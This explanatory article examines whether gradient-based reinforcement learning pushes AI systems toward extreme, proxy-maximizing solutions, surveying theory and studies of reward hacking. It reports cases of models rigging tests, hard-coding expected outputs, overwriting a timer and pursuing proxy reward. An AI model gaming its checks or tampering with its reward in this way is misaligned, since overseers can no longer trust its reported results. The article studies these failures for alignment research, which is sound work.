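# Training pressure as the source of extreme solutions in gradient-trained AI systems

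## What is edge instantiation, and how does gradient training work?

Edge instantiation is a hypothesized problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A designer gives a machine a goal in the form of a score, and the machine finds the option with the highest score, which turns out to be a strange, extreme version of what the designer had in mind. An option that scores high but isn't what the designer wanted is called an edge. The hypothesis is that machines that maximize a score tend to choose edges because, for most objectives, the highest-scoring option is an edge.

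The argument was about agents that compare possible plans and carry out the best one. Most AI systems now in use are instead neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting their internal numbers a little at a time so that their outputs score better. The finished network may never weigh plans against a score, but the training process does work to raise one. How much of the argument applies to these networks therefore depends on how training raises the score.

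### The classical argument

The standard statement of the idea is *Edge instantiation*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on alignment. Its first example is based on a suggestion by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, that AIs should have the goal of making humans smile. A system could learn to recognize smiles from photographs, and Hibbard meant the goal to bring about happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts smiles, the best plan is to make as many as possible, which means making each one as small as possible. A system could choose this plan without malice and without misreading the goal.

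Yudkowsky distinguishes edge instantiation from ordinary ambiguity. Many different things count as "smiles", so a machine that picked among them at random would sometimes surprise its owner. A maximizer's surprises all tend toward the extreme, because extreme options score highest.

The other main example is the sorcerer's apprentice. An owner tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and the agent floods the workshop. In the simplest version, the score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than 4. Suppose the owner then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, the helpers build more helpers, and the workshop still floods.

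Or suppose the owner caps the score, giving 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent still cannot be certain of success, because a helper might break down or somebody might tip the water out. It can raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself and repeatedly refilling the cauldron. An agent that maximizes expected score prefers to do this, because its expected score rises from 0.999 to 0.9999.

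Yudkowsky also considers a weaker agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop meets that threshold too. The part of the system that proposes plans determines which acceptable plan the agent carries out, and if that part optimizes for something else, such as minimal disk use in Yudkowsky's example, the result can still be extreme. One strongly optimizing stage anywhere can be enough for this to happen. This matters for trained systems because training is an optimizing stage that happens before the agent acts.

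The idea of edge instantiation rests on two assumptions. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a capable optimizer does not automatically care what people really meant. The other is that human values are complicated. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be the one people want. Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced agents. He expects the problem to be much milder in weak ones, and considers it hard to patch but not unsolvable.

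### Why ignored variables go to extremes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the mechanism in general terms in the online discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay that dismisses fears of AI takeover as mythology. He observed that when a system optimizes over n variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values.

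Suppose a machine has 100 units of material and is scored on the number of smiles it makes. It can make 100 smiles of size 1 or 100,000 of size 0.001. In general, it can make 100/s smiles of size s. The designer didn't include size in the score, but reducing s always raises the score, so a maximizer shrinks the smiles until physics prevents any further shrinking.

Size goes to an extreme here because the size and number of smiles draw on the same budget of material. If yellow and blue smiles use equal amounts of material, neither color scores higher, so chance or habit determines the color. Russell's "often" allows for this exception.

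*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of edge instantiation. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Raising an attribute uses up limited resources, which the model represents as a constraint, and each attribute has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The machine improves the proxy continuously and, given unlimited time, raises it as high as the constraint allows.

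Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a state need not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

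A further theorem gives the conditions under which the end state can be arbitrarily bad. For any chosen utility level u, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as u must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also have a low enough minimum value. Under these conditions, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility to u or below. Compactness is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that the machine pushes to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The compactness condition is typically met through diminishing returns, where another unit of resources adds less utility the more of an attribute the world already has.

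Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, an even split sets each one to 5, for a total utility of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest when those two are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. Moving from the even split to that point raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1. In their own run, which starts from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

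The theorems hold for any optimization algorithm, but they assume that optimization runs to completion on a fixed proxy. That assumption does not fit gradient training well, because real training runs stop and designers revise the reward along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can help. If the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough, a person can secure steady gains by repeatedly switching the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most.

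### Six premises

The classical argument breaks down into six premises. A training process could satisfy some of them and fail others.

1. *The optimizer searches widely.* It reaches options that the designer never considered. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* has a real case. In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, and expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that a device which encrypts very regular data and then reveals the key would serve the goal far better.

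2. *The optimizer takes the top-scoring option.* A process that settled for a typical good option would mostly land on the ordinary cases the designer had in mind.

3. *Ignored variables go to extremes.* This is Russell's remark, with the qualification that the variable must trade off against something the objective counts.

4. *Capping the objective does not stop the push.* Once more water earns nothing, the agent goes on buying certainty.

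5. *Banning one extreme leads to the next.* In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers penalize a happiness-maximizing AI for giving people heroin. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. The premise needs a domain too rich for anyone to list every neighboring option. Nobody would have this trouble in tic-tac-toe.

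6. *New options or settings bring out worse extremes.* While a system is weak, its best way to get smiles may be to make people happy, and every test goes well. Give the same system molecular manufacturing, runs the example in *context disaster*, and the same goal now favors the tiny faces.

### Loss, reward and the policy gradient

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The loss measures how badly the network is doing during training. The gradient of the loss is a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then measures again and repeats. Language models first train this way for a long time on existing text, where the loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the word that came next.

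Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, works from scores on the model's own attempts. Here the trained model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it writes in response. One sampled attempt is a rollout. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, a grader scores them, the optimizer takes a gradient step, and the cycle repeats for thousands or even millions of batches. The quantity to raise is the average reward over rollouts, so the step now goes uphill. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes it as

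θ ← θ + η ĝ

where ĝ is an estimate of the gradient of average reward and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The score in this loop is a proxy reward, which approximates what the designers want but never matches it completely. In conversation training, the grader is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it is usually a check that marks each answer right or wrong. An exploit is a behavior that earns proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward hacking is the use of exploits, whether or not the model has any internal representation of a reward.

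*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the gradient of a model's average reward over every text it might write. The average reward is the sum, over all possible rollouts y, of the probability π(y) times the reward R(y). Changing the parameters changes the probabilities, so the gradient is the sum of R(y) ∇π(y). That sum has far too many terms to calculate, but ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y). Substituting this turns the sum into an average of R(y) ∇ log π(y) over rollouts that the policy itself produces, which can be estimated from a sample.

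One refinement makes the estimate much less noisy. Training subtracts a baseline from the reward, typically the reward that the policy earns on average for that prompt. The expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all rollouts must add up to 1 and a constant added to every reward therefore pushes in no direction. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, A: how much better the rollout scored than the baseline. The policy gradient is then

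∇J(θ) = average over rollouts of [ A(y) × ∇ log π(y) ]

where J is the average reward. The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout y more likely. The advantage decides whether to go that way, and how far. With a positive advantage the update makes the rollout more likely, with a negative one less likely, and with an advantage near zero it does almost nothing. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), methods of this family are the most common reinforcement learning algorithms for language models after pretraining.

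A popular way to get the baseline is to let the model attempt the same prompt several times and compare the attempts with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has the formula for the advantage of attempt i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

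If two of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, with reward 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. In its usual form, the method applies an attempt's advantage to every word in it, helpful or not. The calculation doesn't depend on how an attempt passed. If one passing attempt repaired the program and the other rewrote the tests so that they could not fail, both get 1.73.

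As Lambert points out in the 2025 text of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making advantages larger on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small there. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.65, whereas each of four successes among eight has an advantage of 1. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the formula would divide zero by zero, so every advantage is zero by convention, as *ExTra* (2026) explains.

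Practical versions also limit how far training moves the policy. DeepSeek's objective clips the update, which discourages large changes to the probability of an attempt in a single round of training. It also subtracts a penalty, called the KL penalty, that grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen reference model. This penalty works against extremes regardless of what the reward favors. But Lambert reports that it has become less common with the shift to training on checkable answers, and that many reasoning projects turn it off entirely.

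### A policy that searches and a process that selects

In the cauldron story, one system thinks of the flood, works out that it scores higher, and carries it out. Gradient training divides this work. The policy produces attempts, perhaps without representing the score internally, and a grader outside the policy scores them. The update then shifts the policy's parameters so that attempts like the better ones become more frequent. Training pressure is the direction and strength of that shift for a given behavior. After enough updates, a model could flood the workshop out of something closer to habit than calculation, even long after the last reward was computed.

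Training also searches over policies, whereas Yudkowsky's agent searches over plans. The agent can in principle jump straight to the best plan it can conceive of. Training starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, using only rollouts the model actually produced.

Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano once discussed a similar point. Commenting on the Arbital article about blocked strategies, Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes an explicitly defined goal with added penalties, because the approach looks hopeless. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". A trained network can fit Christiano's view by not maximizing an explicit goal, while its training process comes closer to the maximization Yudkowsky described, though some researchers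 dispute that training maximizes reward.

A policy produced by training can still search. A model that reasons at length before it acts can list several plans and choose among them. Training has shaped both the plans it lists and the standard it uses to choose.

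## Does gradient training maximize reward, or only reinforce what earned it?

The claim that training maximizes reward can mean that the finished model wants reward and acts to get it, that updates tend to raise the policy's expected reward, or that training eventually finds the policy with the highest reward. Updates could keep raising reward without producing a model that wants it or ever reaching the best policy.

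Edge instantiation depends mostly on how close training comes to the highest-scoring policy, though much of the debate has been about the model's goals. If the highest-scoring policy is an extreme solution and training finds it, that solution appears whatever the model's goals are.

### Does the trained model want reward?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training does not in general produce models whose goal is reward. The essay is about policy gradient methods, in which reward is a number used to update the model after it has acted. The update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Turner proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that the system would want.

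Turner's example is an AI that learns to put away trash. A person presses a button whenever trash lands in the can, and each press triggers an update. At those moments the network is processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen routines for spotting trash and picking it up. If the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened routines that aim at the button. If it has come to value tidiness, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of tidying.

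Turner argued that training does not have to produce reward maximizers just because it selects for high reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally try to maximize their fitness. Selection also favors whatever is correlated with reward. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal.

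Critics answered that a simple training algorithm can produce a policy that does pursue reward. In a hypothetical example, pulling the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right gives 0. A small network with no input learns by policy gradient to pull the left lever. If the levers are swapped after training, it keeps pulling left and gets no reward, as Turner's account would suggest. A second network has memory, receives a record of its recent rewards, and is trained by the same method through many swaps. With its parameters frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switches. This network tracks which lever gives the reward and pursues it, even though the training algorithm contains no model of the levers.

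This example shows that such policies are possible, but they require a task that makes tracking reward useful and a network that receives information about the reward. Language models often meet both conditions to some degree, since they can read the instructions and sometimes the tests used to grade them.

Some critics went further and argued that training should be expected to favor policies that pursue reward, because when getting the reward requires different actions from finishing the task, a capable model does better by working out what earns reward. This argument is strongest for models that already reason about reward during training, because an update can only strengthen reasoning that occurs.

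Another reply is that reward is an optimization target for capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful, even though the policies they train need not have it as a goal. These researchers design algorithms to produce policies that score well, and drop algorithms that don't. Their choice between training methods adds another stage of optimization.

When language models later began to exploit their tests often, some readers took this as a refutation of Turner. Turner replied in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. A model that hard-codes a test's expected outputs has found an unintended solution to its task. A reward optimizer, in Turner's sense, would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one, and might, for instance, overwrite the stored score. Turner thinks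 the hacking observed so far is almost entirely of the hard-coding kind.

In the later essay, Turner also withdraws his 2022 argument that a system early in reinforcement learning knows nothing about reward and so was unlikely to come to seek it. Language models read about reward during pretraining, so they may have thoughts about reward from the start, which training could then strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce them spontaneously. It is hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it is seeking reward, because "To get higher reward, I should do X" could express a goal or be a loose way of talking about doing well.

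Commenters on Turner's later essay questioned how sharp the distinction is. One described an AI that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Whether this was reward tampering depends on whether the timer counts as part of the reward function or as an input to it. Another commenter saw little practical difference, because a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that the distinction changes what developers should protect, and that models that keep learning after release may well have such a signal.

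Despite the contrast between their papers' titles, both sides accept that updates strengthen behavior that scored well, including exploits, and that a trained policy may or may not pursue reward. They disagree about how often trained policies will pursue it.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, offers a clearer vocabulary for this dispute. Reward hacking keeps its usual meaning, the use of exploits. A model is reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. Either can occur without the other, which gives four cases:

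| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses an exploit** | A model sees that it could hard-code a test's answers, concludes that this would score higher, and does it | A game-playing agent steers a racing boat in circles because that collects points |
| **Behaves as intended** | A model sees that it could hard-code the answers, expects a grader to catch it, and writes the program properly | A model writes the program without considering how it will score |

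The two models in the bottom row may produce identical programs and receive identical rewards, so an update based only on those rewards cannot distinguish the calculating model from the other. Their behavior differs when the calculating model believes that nobody will check its work, which is when Meinke expects it to misbehave.

Meinke thinks current models have largely converged on reward-seeking, but Meinke's term also covers a model that tries to please whatever kind of grader it imagines, without considering the training reward itself. Such a model could still prefer finishing a task to overwriting its score. Meinke could therefore be right about today's models without contradicting Turner, because none of them would have to be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

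Classical edge instantiation most resembles the top left cell, where a system works out that an extreme option scores higher and takes it. The boat also reached an extreme, but it had no concept of reward. Whether training produces an extreme like the boat's depends on what the training process can find.

### Does training find the best policy?

Few people dispute that training tends to raise reward. With an exact gradient and a small enough step, expected reward does not fall. When the gradient is estimated from sampled rollouts, a single update can lower expected reward, but the direction is right on average.

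Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular methods increase closely related objectives when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, increases the average of p over all questions. A method that trains only on the model's correct answers increases something close to log p. GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, increases something close to arcsin √p.

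All three quantities grow whenever p grows, so the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each question. The slope of log p is 1/p, so a small gain in p on a question with a 1% success rate counts 50 times as much as the same gain on one with a 50% rate. Under REINFORCE, the two gains count equally. In every case, the best possible policy puts all its probability on answers that the grader marks correct.

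Theorists have proved that training reaches the best policy, but only in simplified settings. In the most basic one, the policy is a table with a separate parameter θ(a) for each action a. The softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities by making π(a) proportional to exp θ(a). With a single situation and an exact gradient, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), each update is

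θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. The term in the last brackets is the action's advantage. The factor π(a) makes each change proportional to how often the policy already takes the action.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that policy gradient training with softmax converges to the best policy even when there are many situations, provided that training has some chance of starting in each of them. The best policy always takes the best action, but softmax gives an action a probability of 1 only if its parameter is infinite, so training keeps getting closer to the best policy without ever reaching it.

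The theorem fits the classical argument well. Suppose an ordinary good answer earns 0.9 and an extreme one earns 1.0. A policy trained this way will eventually give the extreme answer almost every time, even though the difference in reward is small and the policy never compares the two.

Training may take a very long time to reach the best policy, however. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/(c²t), where t is the number of updates and c is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. Their example has three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, in that order, the policy is close to the best one after 100 updates. When they are 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape.

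The update rule explains the delay. In the slow case, the average reward at the start is 0.149. The best action's parameter rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, and the second-best action's at 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038. The second-best action's parameter rises faster because the policy tries that action more often. Once that action dominates, the average reward is nearly 0.9, so the best action is only slightly better than average, and the policy rarely tries it. Training is likewise slow to reinforce an edge that the model seldom tries and that beats normal behavior by a small margin.

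Training can take far longer on long tasks. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with at most three actions in each situation. They gave the method exact gradients and a policy that starts with equal probabilities. The situations form a chain, and training can settle on the right action in one only after it has done so further along. Each main link takes at least roughly as long as the link two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one link takes 1,000 updates, the link two places later takes about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing take 5.6 million and 13 billion. The problem is a deliberate worst case, and most problems are presumably easier. But it shows that a method can be proven to converge eventually and still make no useful progress in any real training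 run.

The requirement that training cover every situation also matters. Mei and colleagues give an example in which training leaves out one of several unconnected situations. The gradient for that situation is zero, so training does not change what the policy does there.

Turner dismissed convergence theorems as irrelevant to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. That is a fair objection to any claim that training must find the maximum, but training still pushes the agent toward the higher-scoring actions among those it does try.

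### What large networks and sampling change

A language model's action is a whole text, and there are too many possible texts to list in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 words. When K actions start out equally likely, Mei and colleagues' bound on the shortfall is 5K²/t, which is too large to be useful at that scale. Reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already made some good answers reasonably likely. Davis and Recht stress that if neither the model nor an engineer can produce a correct answer, no version of policy gradient can make progress.

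Large networks also share parameters between actions, so making one action more likely changes the probability of others, and policy gradient can get stuck below the best reward. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) show this in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* with four actions that earn 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two parameters, a and b. The actions' scores, which softmax turns into probabilities, are −2b, b, −a and 2a. No choice of a and b ranks all four correctly. Ranking the 9 above the 8 requires a negative b, and ranking the 7 above the 6 requires a negative a, but then the 7 outranks the 8.

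From the chosen starting point, the policy settles on the action worth 8. A policy that takes the action worth 9 exists, but every path to it leads through policies with lower reward. If the second and third actions swap formulas, a correct ranking becomes possible and training reaches 9 from any start. In the worst case, a problem with shared parameters has exponentially many such traps. These results are for scores that are linear in the parameters, which a deep network's are not, so they don't estimate how often real training gets stuck.

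Real training also works from samples. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) found that plain policy gradient still converges to the best action in the tabular setting, meaning that the probability of a remaining shortfall goes to zero. Natural policy gradient, a variant that is much faster with exact gradients, has some chance of settling permanently on a worse action when it works from samples.

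The reason is a feedback loop. In the sampled version that Mei and colleagues studied, with positive rewards and no baseline, each update adds η × r(a)/π(a) to the parameter of the action the policy took and leaves the others unchanged. A mediocre action becomes more likely just because the policy tried it, so the policy tries it again and may never sample the better action again. They also proved that, without outside information about which actions are best, no method can both converge faster than 1/t and be guaranteed to reach the best action. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, is often interpreted as a form of natural policy gradient, so this weakness may affect it too.

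*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) attributes this kind of lock-in to the policy generating its own training data. One remedy is to sample from a different policy that keeps every action reasonably likely. Language models trained with right-or-wrong rewards can get stuck in a similar way. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) shows that a model confident in a wrong answer earns zero each time and gets no gradient to change it.

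For networks of practical size, theory supports a weaker claim than the classical premise that the optimizer takes the top-scoring option. Training starts from the pretrained model, increases reward among the behaviors that the model samples, and may stop at a local peak. This makes the most extreme solution less certain, but it does not make the result safe, because a local peak can also be extreme.

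### Prediction and reward have different best policies

The best policy can be more or less extreme, depending on what training measures. Pretraining measures how well the model predicts existing text, so a model scores best by matching the data.

Suppose that, after a certain phrase, the next word in the data is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. If the model gives "tea" the probability p, its average loss is

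−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 with natural logarithms. It rises to about 1.39 at p = 0.99, because the logarithm heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something that does happen.

Now suppose that a grader gives "tea" a reward of 0.7 and "coffee" a reward of 0.3. The average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

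Average reward rises linearly with p and is highest at p = 1. A model that kept the original proportions would earn 0.58, and one that always wrote "tea" would earn 0.7. Because average reward is always linear in the probabilities, always choosing the top-scoring option does at least as well as any mixture, even when that option is an extreme one.

The updates in pretraining and reinforcement learning look much alike. Davis and Recht note that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards resembles ordinary supervised learning, except that the model generates the examples it learns from. In pretraining, human writing fixes how common each continuation should be, whereas in reinforcement learning these proportions change as the policy changes. The average reward contains no term that keeps them close to those of ordinary text.

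*RL2ML* (2026) defines a continuous family of objectives that runs from average reward to likelihood, the measure used in pretraining, and beyond. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses the pretraining measure, rewarding a model with the log probability it gives to a reference answer. But a logarithm alone doesn't make the best policy resemble human writing. If a grader marks many answers correct, Davis and Recht's log p objective is still highest when all the probability is on those answers, however strange some of them are.

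An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions, does change which policy is best. Mei and colleagues show that the best policy then makes each action's probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), where r(a) is the action's reward and τ is the strength of the bonus. In their example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, setting τ to 0.1 gives the top action a probability of about 73% and the second about 27%. If the top action were an extreme solution, the policy would still take it most of the time.

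The effect of training also depends on how finely the reward is graded. A pass-or-fail grader gives a repaired program and a rigged test the same reward of 1, so a policy can reach the maximum without using any exploit. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes the target of such training as the model's own distribution, restricted to the answers that earn reward. If one in ten of a model's passing attempts rigs the test, so does one in ten of the attempts in that target. A finely graded score, such as a reward model's rating, rarely produces ties. It can rank a slightly more extreme answer above a normal one every time, which is much closer to the situation of Yudkowsky's maximizer.

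## How extreme are the solutions that training has produced?

Researchers have recorded many exploits in trained systems, but only some are extreme enough to count as edges. Many are ordinary shortcuts, which earn about the same reward as doing the task as intended but take less effort. Others rely on a software bug and reveal little about the objective.

### Boats and simulated traffic

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet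 it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

The circling boat is an extreme solution that did not need a bug, because the game gives points for the targets it circled to hit. It scored more than a boat could by completing the course normally, and Google DeepMind (2020) pointed out that the points for targets had made circling the optimal policy.

One boat can't show how often training ends this way. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran a more systematic test using simulators of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, plus the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and measured the true reward each proxy stood for. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks got lower true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped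 suddenly at a certain size, and the agent's behavior changed at the same point.

In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars that merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true goal includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The many cars already on the highway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the people on the ramp remained stuck.

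This solution is also at an edge, and it fits Russell's remark about ignored variables. Merging slows the highway, so the agent gives up the ramp cars' progress entirely to gain speed on the highway. But this case is unusually favorable to the hypothesis, because it was the only one Pan and colleagues tested in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated.

The other failures were milder. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also counted the political damage of acting before the danger was visible. In the insulin simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Some designers would prefer these policies, so they are better described as different trade-offs than as extreme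 solutions.

Training on the game Riverraid produced nothing more extreme than the exploitation of a bug. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks mostly improved on both the proxy and the true score. But some agents triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running.

With another Riverraid proxy, which penalized jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Language models trained on learned rewards show the same pattern.

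### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to compare pairs of responses. In the main experiments, they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained language models to score well on a proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

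They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely training has made them. At a KL divergence of 9, a typical response is about e⁹, or 8,000, times as likely as it was at the start. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

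R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score is 0 at the start, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The curve then runs as follows:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.14 |
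| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 25 | −1.09 |

The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, here at a KL divergence of about 55. By a divergence of 400, nearly all of the gains from training are gone, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before training. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

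Larger proxy models had a smaller β, while α stayed almost the same. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak to about 3.0 and moves it to a KL divergence of about 400. Periodically training a new proxy on fresh comparisons should also help. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, splitting the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k.

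Gao and colleagues consider two reasons why a proxy misleads. The first is random error. If the proxy equals the gold score plus normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. The second reason, which they use to explain why the gold score does fall, is that the policy starts to produce text outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that range, so the proxy learns to favor length. Training can then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues did see trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better, which is a small-scale example of an extreme solution.

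But a falling gold score, which is itself the output of an imperfect model, doesn't prove that the responses are extreme. Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). With n = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The tornado is a bad answer but hardly an extreme one, and the pothole had a higher gold score than the sponge.

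The more capable policy did not fare worse in these experiments. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but performance peaked for both at nearly the same KL divergence. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found sudden drops, but the two studies varied different things, and Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes.

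*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Here the formula related d to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used newer models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak by only about 40%.

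They also proved a limit in a simplified model, where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

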